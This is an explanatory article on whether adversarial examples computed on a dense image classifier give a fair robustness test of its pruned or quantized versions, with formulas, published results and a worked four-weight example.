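# Testing compressed neural networks with attacks made on the original model

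## What are compressed models and adversarial examples?

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function turns inputs, such as photographs, into the right outputs, such as the label "dog". Networks that do this well tend to have millions or billions of weights. That is too many for the memory and battery of many phones and cameras, and it makes the networks expensive to run even on servers. Developers therefore often compress a network before they deploy it. The full-size, full-precision network is the dense model, and the version that needs less memory or computation is the compressed model. The usual compression methods are pruning, which removes weights, and quantization, which stores them with fewer bits.

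An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a neural network give a wrong answer. To test whether a compressed model resists such inputs, developers commonly run it on adversarial examples that they computed on the dense model. How much they learn from this test depends on how much compression changes the network's function and on how the attack finds its examples.

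### Pruning

Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, write it as a multiplication. Take the array W of weights in one layer and a mask M of the same shape, whose entries are all 0 or 1. The pruned weights are

W′ = W ⊙ M

where ⊙ means entry by entry. In the simplest scheme the mask is 0 wherever the absolute value of the weight falls below a threshold, and 1 everywhere else. With a threshold of 0.1, the weights (0.8, −0.03, 0.05, −0.6) become (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6).

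Setting weights to zero usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and developers recover it by fine-tuning, which means training the remaining weights further with the others held at zero. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, used this method to cut AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million. Neither lost accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With fine-tuning, they could remove about eight ninths of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with about half without it. But fine-tuning also changes the remaining weights, so a pruned network differs from its dense model in those as well as in the weights that were removed.

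This is unstructured pruning, since the zeros can fall anywhere. It shrinks the file more reliably than it speeds up the computation. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) points out that the fully connected layers of VGG-16 hold 90% of the weights but do less than 1% of the arithmetic. Scattered zeros also need special software or hardware before they save any time. The paper proposes filter pruning instead. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across an image and produces one map of features. The method adds up the absolute values of the weights in each filter and deletes the filters with the smallest sums, along with their feature maps and the weights in the next layer that read those maps. It then retrains the network. The result is an ordinary network with fewer filters, which standard software runs faster. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images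 in ten classes, this cut the computation of VGG-16 by 34% and of the deeper ResNet-110 by up to 38%, at close to the original accuracy.

Semi-structured pruning is a compromise that zeroes a fixed number of weights in every small group. The 2025 survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* attributes much of the method's recent spread to hardware, noting that NVIDIA's Ampere and Hopper chips support the pattern with two zeros in every four weights.

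### Quantization

Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds them to a grid. In the simplest version that Nagel, Amjad and colleagues describe in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021), a step size s fixes the spacing of the grid, and a number x becomes

x̂ = s · clamp(round(x / s))

where "clamp" keeps the integer inside the range that the available bits can hold. Suppose the step is 0.1. Then 0.234 becomes 2.34 after the division, 2 after rounding and 0.2 at the end. The number 0.166 becomes 1.66, then 2, then also 0.2. The two values were different and are now equal. Rounding can push values apart as well: 0.249 goes to 0.2 and 0.251 goes to 0.3, so a gap of 0.002 becomes a gap of 0.1.

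The clamp causes a separate error. Four bits hold the integers from −8 to 7, so with a step of 0.1 the grid ends at 0.7, and a weight of 1.1 is stored as 0.7. A larger step would cover a wider range but would also increase the rounding error, which can reach half a step. A network can therefore have several 8-bit versions, depending on how the grids are chosen, and their accuracy can differ greatly. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, stored the weights of MobileNet-v1, a small image classifier, in 8 bits. With one grid for each layer, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.9% to 0.1%. With a separate grid for each filter, it was 70.4%.

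Weight-only quantization rounds only the weights. A developer can do it without any data, and going from 32 bits to 8 makes the file four times smaller. Weight-and-activation quantization also rounds the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from each input. The developer needs sample inputs, called calibration data, to find out how large the activations get. Researchers who work on language models write the two bit widths as W8A8 or W4A8, meaning 8-bit or 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, as *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) explains. Rounding both saves more computation and storage, but *SliderQuant* (2026) notes that it is more sensitive to quantization error.

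Rounding a network's activations affects adversarial inputs differently from rounding its weights. Rounded weights are fixed once, and the network still responds continuously to its input. Rounded activations make the response change in steps. A small change to the input may then disappear because the clean and altered activations round to the same value, an effect that *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) calls quantization shift. A stepped response also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change the input. This can cause gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients are useless to the attacker.

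Developers can quantize a network after training (post-training quantization) or during it (quantization-aware training). *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains that post-training quantization adjusts only the settings of the grid, while quantization-aware training also adjusts the underlying weights. Rounding makes this second method harder because training, like many attacks, follows slopes, and the rounding function is flat between its steps. The usual solution is simulated quantization. In the forward pass, the software rounds each value and converts it back to floating point. In the backward pass, it computes the slope as if the rounding had not happened, as long as the value lies inside the grid's range. This substitute slope is called the straight-through estimator, and attackers can use it too.

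In Krishnamoorthi's tests, post-training quantization to 8 bits kept a wide range of image classifiers within 2% of their full-precision accuracy, and quantization-aware training narrowed the gap to 1%. With 4-bit weights, even quantization-aware training lost 2% to 10%. According to *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026), weight-only post-training quantization to 3 or 4 bits is now a standard way to deploy language models, with only a few hundred text samples for calibration and no retraining.

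Distillation, another common way to get a small model, trains a student network to match the outputs of a larger teacher (Hao, Awatramani et al., *A Tale of Two Models*, 2022). The student has its own weights rather than an edited copy of the teacher's, so findings about pruned and quantized models may not apply to it.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why a tiny change to an image can matter. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies n input numbers by n weights and adds the results. An attacker raises each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative. Every change increases the sum, which grows by ε · m · n in total, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000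 numbers. If ε and m are both 0.01, the sum grows by about 15, even though no number in the image changes by more than a hundredth of its range.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the output, because its effects cancel out on average. The attacker needs the signs of the weights, or the signs of the gradient for a whole network, so they have to compute the perturbation on a particular model.

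The perturbation budget, or ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. It is meaningful only with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the common norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 0.01 to every number in that photograph gives an L∞ size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 3.9. Changing a single number by 0.5 gives 0.5 under both norms. An L∞ budget of 0.01 therefore allows only the first change, while an L2 budget of 1 allows only the second. Carlini and Wagner add that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

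### How the attacks work

Most attacks use the loss L(θ, x, y), the quantity that training makes small. It measures how badly a model with weights θ does on input x when the right answer is y. The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to make the loss large. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each number in the input to increase the loss. FGSM moves every number by the full budget in that direction. This is the best possible L∞ attack on a linear classifier with two classes, but only a rough approximation of the best attack on a deep network, because the gradient changes as the input changes.

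Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. From the current point xₜ, the next is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the point to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Under an L∞ budget, the projection clips the change to each input value so that it stays between −ε and ε. A single step of size ε from the original input is the same as FGSM.

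An attacker usually repeats PGD from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss. Their argument also assumes that the gradients show how to increase the loss, and rounding can make that assumption false.

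FGSM and PGD limit the size of the perturbation and try to increase the model's loss as much as possible within that limit. Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced one such attack. If the boundary between two classes is flat, the shortest path across is perpendicular to it, and a formula gives the exact length. A real network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool treats them as flat near the current point, takes the shortest step, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's on small images and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet, but they are not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

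The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty that stays positive until the model gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and the attack tries different values of c to find the smallest that still works. Another setting controls how confident the model must be in the wrong label, which matters when the attacker plans to use the example on another model. An example that barely crosses one model's boundary can easily be on the correct side of a slightly different model's boundary, and Carlini and Wagner proposed high-confidence examples for testing this kind of transfer.

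### Robust accuracy, direct attacks and transferred attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. The measured value depends on the attack as well as the model, since a better attack might find adversarial examples that this one missed. It is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof, which Carlini and Wagner describe as much harder to get.

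In a direct attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on the model under test, while in a transferred attack, the attacker computes it on one model and applies it to another. The two can give quite different accuracies for the same network. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 64% accuracy under transferred attacks and 46% under direct PGD. The network therefore classified at least 18% of the test images correctly under the transferred attack but incorrectly under the direct one.

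### Why the deployed model is often not the tested one

A company that puts a neural network on phones has to fit it to many kinds of hardware. Hao and colleagues cite an estimate from Facebook that its networks run on more than 2,000 different chips, in tens of thousands of phone and tablet models. One dense original may therefore need thousands of compressed versions. The average accuracy of these versions is close to the original's, so operators typically validate and debug only the original. Developers also typically train only the original to resist attacks, because that training takes a lot of computation.

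People sometimes compress models that someone else tested. Zhao and colleagues describe firms that take a public model and shrink it for their own devices. Compressing a language model takes little effort. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp, offers several bit widths and is common on personal devices. It also reports that quantization typically cuts memory use by a factor of two to eight.

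An operator cannot work out from general principles how compression changed a model's robustness. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the experiments and found that plain quantization or pruning made networks more robust in some and less robust in others. An operator who wants a figure for each compressed version therefore has to measure it. With thousands of versions, reusing the adversarial examples already computed on the dense model takes less computation than generating new ones for each version.

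## How is a compressed model usually tested with attacks made on the original?

The transfer test judges a compressed model by adversarial examples computed on its dense original. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Spear* (2024), describe it as the usual practice. It goes roughly like this:

1. Run both models on ordinary test inputs and check that the compressed model has kept its accuracy.
2. Run an attack on the dense model to turn each test input into an adversarial example.
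3. Run both models on these adversarial examples and record the accuracy of each.
4. Compare the two accuracies. If they are close, treat the compressed model as equally robust.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, for example, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested a dense MobileNet that labelled 79.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After they pruned 10% of its filters and trained it further, it labelled 83.7% correctly. On FGSM examples made for the dense network, the dense network labelled 12.0% correctly and the pruned one 12.4%, so the pruned network passes the test.

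The two accuracies in the last step measure different things, because the attack is direct on the dense model but transferred to the compressed one. If the compressed model scores higher, it may be more robust, or the examples may work less well on it because they were made for the dense model. Yu and colleagues also object that the test ignores inputs that fool only the compressed model.

### Why developers use the test

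Reusing attacks made on the original model can save a lot of computation. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked networks that decode brain signals, using 20 steps of PGD from each of five random starting points. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so each input takes 100 of each. Testing the finished example on another network takes one forward pass. Attacking ten compressed versions directly would take 1,000 passes in each direction per input, while the transfer test takes 100 in each direction plus ten forward passes. Vora and colleagues report that their examples took from a few hours to days to generate.

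The same adversarial examples can be used to test very different networks. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) studies adversarial patches, which are small visible regions that an attacker adds to an image. The paper uses patches made on a 32-bit ResNet-20 to attack 8-, 5-, 4- and 2-bit versions of three other architectures.

The test also needs no gradients from the compressed model, which may be unavailable. PyTorch, for example, supports only the forward pass for quantized operations, according to its *Introduction to Quantization*. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes direct gradient attacks on 8-bit hardware as impossible because the gradients are discontinuous, and uses a substitute model to compute the attack. O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) had the same difficulty attacking 8-bit networks directly in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network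 Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*. They took the gradients from the full-precision counterparts, so their figures for "direct" attacks on quantized networks come from transferred attacks. They found that quantization made the networks slightly more robust, but slightly wrong gradients could produce that result even if quantization had no effect on robustness.

Simulated quantization avoids this problem for a developer who has the compressed model's weights and settings. Rehman and Shafique attacked simulated 8-bit networks, then ran the same inputs through the 8-bit software on a small computer. The predictions agreed in 95% to 98% of cases. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2024) notes that the architectures and gradients of compressed models are usually unavailable, so an outside tester may not have this option.

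Finally, the test matches a realistic attacker. When a firm builds a product on a public model, an attacker can download that model, compute adversarial examples on it and try them on the product. Vora and colleagues justify their benchmark this way, noting that the architectures and weights of large networks such as ResNets are widely available. Against an attacker who has only the public model, accuracy under transferred attacks is the right measure, provided that the tester's attacks are as good as the attacker's. But when the compressed model runs on a phone or camera, anyone who buys the device also gets a copy of the model. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker has the compressed version.

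### Three attack scenarios

In work first posted in 2018, Zhao and colleagues grouped attacks by which model the attacker can use and which one they want to fool.

| Scenario | Attack computed on | Attack run on | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed to itself | Compressed model | The same compressed model | Someone who buys the product and studies it |
| Dense to compressed | Dense model | Each compressed model | Someone who finds the public model behind a product |
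| Compressed to dense | Compressed model | Dense model | Someone who buys a cheap product to attack the hidden original |

The transfer test uses the dense-to-compressed scenario. The compressed-to-dense scenario worried Zhao and colleagues because an attacker who succeeded there could also attack other products. In one of their examples, an alarm company ships a compressed intruder detector in consumer cameras. An intelligence agency could buy a camera, learn to fool its detector and then use the same inputs on government equipment derived from the same dense model.

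Rezaei and Liu, who knew of no other study of attacks on compression at the time, thought the two scenarios involving different models were more interesting. They reasoned that when an attacker has the target itself, ordinary attacks apply and compression needs no special study. That approach is sensible for finding new kinds of attack, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to know a compressed model's robust accuracy, because measuring that requires attacks made on the compressed model itself.

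### What happened on two small networks

Zhao and colleagues ran all three scenarios on two image classifiers. LeNet5 has 431,000 weights and recognised 99.36% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. CifarNet has 1.3 million weights and reached 85.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They pruned individual weights with a method that lets a deleted weight return if it later becomes useful. They also made quantized versions by rounding both weights and activations. After either kind of compression, they retrained LeNet5 for 350 passes through the training data and CifarNet for 300.

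They used three attacks. Iterative FGSM repeats the FGSM step, in this case 12 times with ε set to 0.02. Iterative FGM follows the gradient itself instead of only its sign, so its steps shrink when the gradient is small. LeNet5 makes so few mistakes that its gradients are tiny, and they had to raise ε to 10 on that network to get an effect. The third attack, DeepFool, ran for five steps on LeNet5 and three on CifarNet. They chose settings that seemed sensible and did not search for the strongest ones, because they were interested in comparing the scenarios, not in the absolute accuracies.

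Light pruning made little difference, and adversarial examples made on either the dense or the pruned model also worked on the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pruning removes weights with little influence and leaves the network's features largely intact, so the same perturbations still work.

When they pruned further, to what they call the preferred density, the network had just enough weights left to match the dense model's accuracy, and examples from the dense model became slightly less effective. Beyond that point, accuracy fell quickly both under attack and on clean images. Examples computed on extremely sparse networks no longer fooled the dense model, but those networks had lost so much accuracy that nobody would deploy them. Within the range that a developer would use, pruning gave only slight protection against attacks from the dense model.

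Above 8 bits, quantization had almost no effect in any of the three scenarios. With fewer bits, adversarial examples transferred less well in both directions, except with iterative FGM on LeNet5. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the change to the loss of integer bits, which hold the whole-number part of a value. With fewer integer bits, large weights are all clipped to the same maximum. An attack made on the quantized network then treats these weights as equally important, although they differ in the dense model. Clipped activations also make it harder for an attacker to cause a mistake by driving one activation far above the rest.

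The experiment does not isolate the effect of clipped activations, which Zhao and colleagues present only as a hypothesis. The 8-bit format had two integer bits and six fractional bits, while the 4-bit format had one and three. Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore also made the rounding steps eight times coarser, from 1/64 to 1/8. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that coarse rounding matters too. At 4 bits, it turned many small weights into zeros, much as pruning does.

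DeepFool was less effective against quantized networks than the other two attacks. Its perturbations are very small, so they may not move a value to the next quantization level.

Zhao and colleagues ran a control with DeepFool to test how much of this transfer comes from the shared origin of the two models. They trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights, computed adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. For LeNet5, 7% of the examples carried over, and for CifarNet, 60%. DeepFool's examples transfer poorly because they barely cross the decision boundary of the network it attacks. The researchers chose such attacks to find a lower limit on how much carries over. The control makes it likely that compressed models resemble their dense originals in a way that separately trained networks don't resemble each other. The size of the difference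 can't be determined from the control, because Zhao and colleagues report the compressed models' results as accuracy curves, not as the share of examples that carried over.

Both networks are very small by current standards. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) also points out that the study covered only a few gradient-based attacks. The study's main conclusion was a warning that an attack developed on one model may work on every other model of the same origin. The transfer test relies on the same similarity between related models, but developers who use the test treat that similarity as reassuring.

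### A larger benchmark of pruned networks

Vora and colleagues tested four families of image classifier: MobileNet, DenseNet121, ResNet50 and VGG19. They trained them all on CIFAR-10, and all but VGG19 also on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. None of the networks was trained to resist attacks. The researchers then pruned between 10% and 50% of the filters, using three rules for choosing which filters to remove, and fine-tuned the networks after each round of pruning.

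For each attack, they turned the whole test set into adversarial examples and ran the dense and pruned networks on them. Four of the seven attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The other three were the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps; Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size; and the universal perturbation attack, which looks for a single change that works on many images.

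These are some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, for networks pruned by the L2 size of the filters:

| Network | Attack | Dense | 10% pruned | 30% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | None | 79.2 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| MobileNet | PGD | 7.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| MobileNet | Universal perturbation | 58.8 | 64.9 | 60.1 | 59.0 |
| DenseNet121 | None | 83.3 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
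| DenseNet121 | Auto-PGD | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| ResNet50 | None | 78.1 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 70.4 |
| ResNet50 | DeepFool | 37.1 | 39.7 | 40.4 | 33.8 |
| ResNet50 | Carlini-Wagner | 68.3 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 60.4 |
| VGG19 | None | 79.6 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| VGG19 | FGSM | 17.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 16.9 |

Most of the numbers change little from left to right. Vora and colleagues conclude that pruning has little effect on robustness, and that developers can have smaller, faster networks without losing any resistance to attack. They also tested adversarial examples from each architecture on the other three and got similar results for dense and pruned versions.

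The researchers' summary makes the changes in accuracy look smaller than they were. They say that the maximum change was mostly within one percentage point, but they calculate it by subtracting the dense network's accuracy from that of the most accurate pruned version. For ResNet50 under Carlini-Wagner, this gives a gain of 4.4 points, even though the version with half its filters pruned lost 7.9. Even by this measure, only 16 of the 28 combinations of network and attack in this set stayed within one point.

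### Were the attacks a fair test?

The Carlini-Wagner attack left the dense networks 67% to 72% accurate on CIFAR-10. These networks had no defence, but their accuracy on clean images was only 78% to 83%, so the attack lowered it by about 10 to 12 points. Accuracy under such a weak attack mostly reflects accuracy on clean images. The half-pruned ResNet50 was 7.9 points less accurate than the dense version under attack, but it was already 7.7 points less accurate on clean images.

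The attack settings are a likely explanation. Vora and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner for at most 10 iterations, while the *carlini wagner* code in another library, the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, allows 1,000 by default. They stopped DeepFool after five iterations, and the attack left the dense networks 37% to 41% accurate, although DeepFool is supposed to continue until the label changes. They write that they kept their attack library's default settings, but the current documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module gives defaults of 100 iterations for DeepFool and an ε of 0.3 for FGSM, instead of the 0.2 that they list. The library may have changed since they used it.

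Other attacks were too strong. PGD and Auto-PGD had a budget of 0.3, and BIM had a budget of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual with budgets of this size, BIM could replace the entire image. A budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 that O'Brien Weiss and colleagues describe as common for CIFAR-10. Under these attacks, nearly every CIFAR-10 network scored below 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so the results can't show which networks are easier to break. Rehman and Shafique observed this in their own experiments, where the results of transferred and direct attacks became more alike as both approached the lowest accuracy they could reach.

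The results on CIFAR-100 are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that robustness stayed about the same. Under Auto-PGD, the dense MobileNet scored 8.6% and its pruned versions about 1%. Under DeepFool, the dense DenseNet121 scored 13.5%, while its pruned versions scored between 31% and 36%.

Extra training may explain some of this. Vora and colleagues trained the dense networks for only 10 passes through the data, then continued training as they pruned. On clean CIFAR-100 images, DenseNet121 rose from 50% to 62% accuracy after they removed a tenth of its filters. The pruned network therefore had more training as well as fewer filters than the dense one. A fairer comparison would have given the dense network the same extra training.

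### Which model did the attacks come from?

Vora and colleagues give two accounts of where their attacks came from. They describe an attacker who doesn't know the dense network's weights and trains a substitute, or surrogate, on the same data. They also use the surrogate to explain why Carlini-Wagner did so little damage. But in the captions of their main CIFAR-10 tables, they say that the examples came from the base model, their name for the dense network, and that they ran them on that model and its pruned versions.

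The captions, taken literally, describe a normal transfer test, with a direct attack on the dense network and transferred attacks on the pruned ones. If the examples instead came from a surrogate model, every network in the study faced only transferred attacks.

The scores are not enough to tell whether any of the examples were made on the tested model itself. A direct attack should usually do at least as much damage as one made on a different architecture, but ResNet50 scored 37.1% on the DeepFool examples supposedly made on it and 36.9% on those made with DenseNet121. MobileNet scored 40.7% on its own supposed examples and 39.2% on DenseNet121's. These results would be less surprising if all the examples came from surrogates, but weak attack settings could also explain them. Until someone repeats the experiment, the captions are the most specific description of what the tables contain.

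On either reading, Vora and colleagues computed no attacks on the pruned networks. Their CIFAR-10 results support the narrower conclusion that filter pruning gives little protection against an attacker who has the dense network or a similar one. They don't show that an attacker who has the pruned network would find it equally hard to fool.

Attacking a compressed model directly may or may not change the conclusion about its robustness. Rehman and Shafique attacked their compressed networks both directly and with attacks made on the dense originals, after checking that more PGD steps did not make the attack stronger. EEGNet quantized to 8 bits was almost equally accurate under direct attack (22.57%) and transferred attack (22.78%). But EEGNet chooses among four classes, so both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing. Their other network, ShallowConvNet, is more informative because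 it stayed about 42% accurate under direct attack. Its accuracy was higher under transferred attack, by about 0.3 percentage points for the 8-bit version and about 1.6 for a version with half its weights pruned.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues obtained a much larger gap by pruning specifically to produce it. They computed PGD examples on the dense network, found the weights that contributed most to its mistakes on them, and removed those weights. When they applied this method across the whole network, the pruned models classified examples from the dense model almost as accurately as clean images on all four architectures they tried. The test favoured the pruned models, because the researchers made its examples from the training images, which they had also used to choose the weights. Direct attacks still fooled the pruned models, and the researchers concluded that none was robust enough to count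 as a defence.

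## What does passing that test prove?

Passing the transfer test doesn't prove that the two models are about equally robust, although developers take it to mean that. The compressed model may be easier to fool than its score suggests, and it may make mistakes on inputs that the dense model gets right.

### How loose the upper bound can be

Accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The gap can be very large, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues found when they retested several published defences in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). One defence put a denoising network in front of an ImageNet classifier. Its designers had attacked the classifier alone and then run the resulting images through the denoiser and classifier together, much as the transfer test reuses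 attacks on a dense model. Uesato and colleagues repeated this with a budget of 2/255 and measured 75% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0% when they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network.

The test was unreliable even though the defended model contained the whole original classifier and so shared weights with the attacked model. But a gap of 75 points would be surprising in an ordinary compressed model, because compression, unlike a denoiser, isn't designed to remove perturbations.

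Direct attacks also give only upper bounds on a network's accuracy under attack. For one handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a bound more than 22 percentage points lower than the one from projected gradient descent (PGD). But a transferred attack usually gives a looser bound than a direct one, because the attacker chose the perturbation to fool a different model.

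A transferred attack may do better than a direct one in the exceptional case of gradient masking, when the direct attack follows useless gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore recommend running both, checking that the transferred attack succeeds less often, and counting an input as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose a direct attack fools a model on 60 of 100 inputs, and a transferred attack fools it on five others. Then at most 35% of the inputs are robust, compared with at most 40% if only the direct attack is counted.

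### The comparison favours the compressed model

Because the transfer test attacks only the dense model directly, the dense model's score is usually the tighter bound.

Suppose both models score 40% in the test. The direct attack missed a way to fool the dense model on 2% of the inputs, and the transferred attack missed a way to fool the compressed model on 8%. The true robust accuracies are then 38% and 32%, so the compressed model is six points less robust despite the equal scores.

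Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If the compressed model scores well below the dense one, even though the attacks were made on the dense one, it is probably less robust, and the test has found specific inputs that fool it. But it may also have been less accurate on clean images to begin with, like the half-pruned ResNet50 that Vora and colleagues tested. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by using only inputs that all the models classify correctly before the attack.

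### Equal accuracies can hide different mistakes

Even if both bounds were exact, two models with the same accuracy could be wrong about different inputs. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which is about replacing an old model with a new one, sorts inputs by whether each model gets them right. The same four groups work for a dense model and its compressed version. Here are two invented results for 1,000 adversarial examples:

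| | First compressed model | Second compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 400 | 250 |
| Both models wrong | 600 | 450 |
| Only the dense model wrong | 0 | 150 |
| Only the compressed model wrong | 0 | 150 |
| Dense accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Compressed accuracy | 40% | 40% |

The first compressed model agrees with the dense model on every example. The second has 150 compressed-only failures, meaning inputs that the compressed model gets wrong and the dense model gets right. Both pass the transfer test with identical scores, because

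compressed accuracy − dense accuracy = (only dense wrong − only compressed wrong) / total

Equal accuracies mean that the two kinds of disagreement are equally common, not that either is rare. For example, the dense and lightly pruned MobileNets that Vora and colleagues tested both scored about 12% under FGSM. Compressed-only failures could therefore make up anywhere from none to about 12% of the examples.

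Developers could count the four groups with little extra work, since they have already run both models on every example. But the count would still miss many compressed-only failures, because the attack is designed to fool the dense model, and a compressed-only failure can appear only on examples where the dense model is still right. PGD left the dense MobileNet 7.4% accurate, so at most 7.4% of the attacked examples could be compressed-only failures, however differently the two networks behaved.

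Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, avoid this problem by attacking each model directly. They count "robustness negative flips", which are inputs where the attack fails to fool the old model but fools the new one. They tested seven CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, running 50 steps of Auto-PGD on 2,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Replacing a classifier with a more robust one still produced robustness negative flips.

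The seven classifiers had different architectures and training, so they probably disagreed more than a dense model and its compressed version would. Still, the result shows that a better average can come with new weaknesses on particular inputs.

### An example with four weights

A small linear classifier shows both ways the inference can fail. Its score is the sum of four inputs weighted by (3, 2, 1.5, 1), and it outputs "yes" if the score is positive. Pruning the two smallest weights leaves (3, 2, 0, 0). Suppose "yes" is the right answer and the attacker wants to push the score below zero with an L2 budget of 1.

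The best attack on the dense model changes the inputs in proportion to its weights, with the opposite sign. The weights have length √(9 + 4 + 2.25 + 1) = 4.03, so the perturbation is

−(3, 2, 1.5, 1) / 4.03 = (−0.74, −0.50, −0.37, −0.25)

The attack made on the dense model lowers that model's score by 4.03, but it lowers the pruned model's score by only 3.22 because the pruned model ignores the last two inputs. The best direct attack on the pruned model uses the whole budget on the first two inputs and lowers its score by 3.61.

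Another perturbation changes only the pruned model's score. Its direction is −(0.6, 0.4, −1.2, −0.8), which becomes (−0.37, −0.25, +0.74, +0.50) when scaled to length 1. In the dense model, lowering the first two inputs reduces the score by 1.61 and raising the last two increases it by 1.61, so the score stays the same. Pruning removed the weights on the last two inputs, so the pruned model's score falls by 1.61.

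The table shows what these perturbations do to three inputs. Each cell gives the dense score first and the pruned score second, and a negative score means a mistake.

| Input | No attack | Attack made on dense model | Attack made on pruned model | Perturbation that cancels in the dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2) | 3.90 / 3.40 | −0.13 / 0.18 | 0.29 / −0.21 | 3.90 / 1.79 |
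| B: (0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4) | 2.50 / 1.50 | −1.53 / −1.72 | −1.11 / −2.11 | 2.50 / −0.11 |
| C: (0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8) | 5.40 / 3.40 | 1.37 / 0.18 | 1.79 / −0.21 | 5.40 / 1.79 |

On input A, an attacker can fool either the dense model or the pruned one within the budget. The transfer test makes the pruned model look more robust because the attack it uses fools only the dense model.

On input B, the transfer test correctly shows that both models can be fooled. But it doesn't show that some perturbation fools the pruned model while leaving the dense score at exactly 2.50. A direct attack on the pruned model doesn't show this either, because it also fools the dense model. Input B isn't a robustness negative flip, because a different perturbation fools the dense model.

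Input C is a robustness negative flip. No perturbation within the budget fools the dense model. The transferred attack also fails on the pruned model, but an attack made directly on the pruned model succeeds.

The two errors therefore need different remedies. When the transfer test overestimates robust accuracy, as on inputs A and C, a direct attack on the compressed model gives a better estimate. Finding disagreements like the one on input B requires a differential attack, which uses both models to search for inputs that only the compressed model gets wrong.

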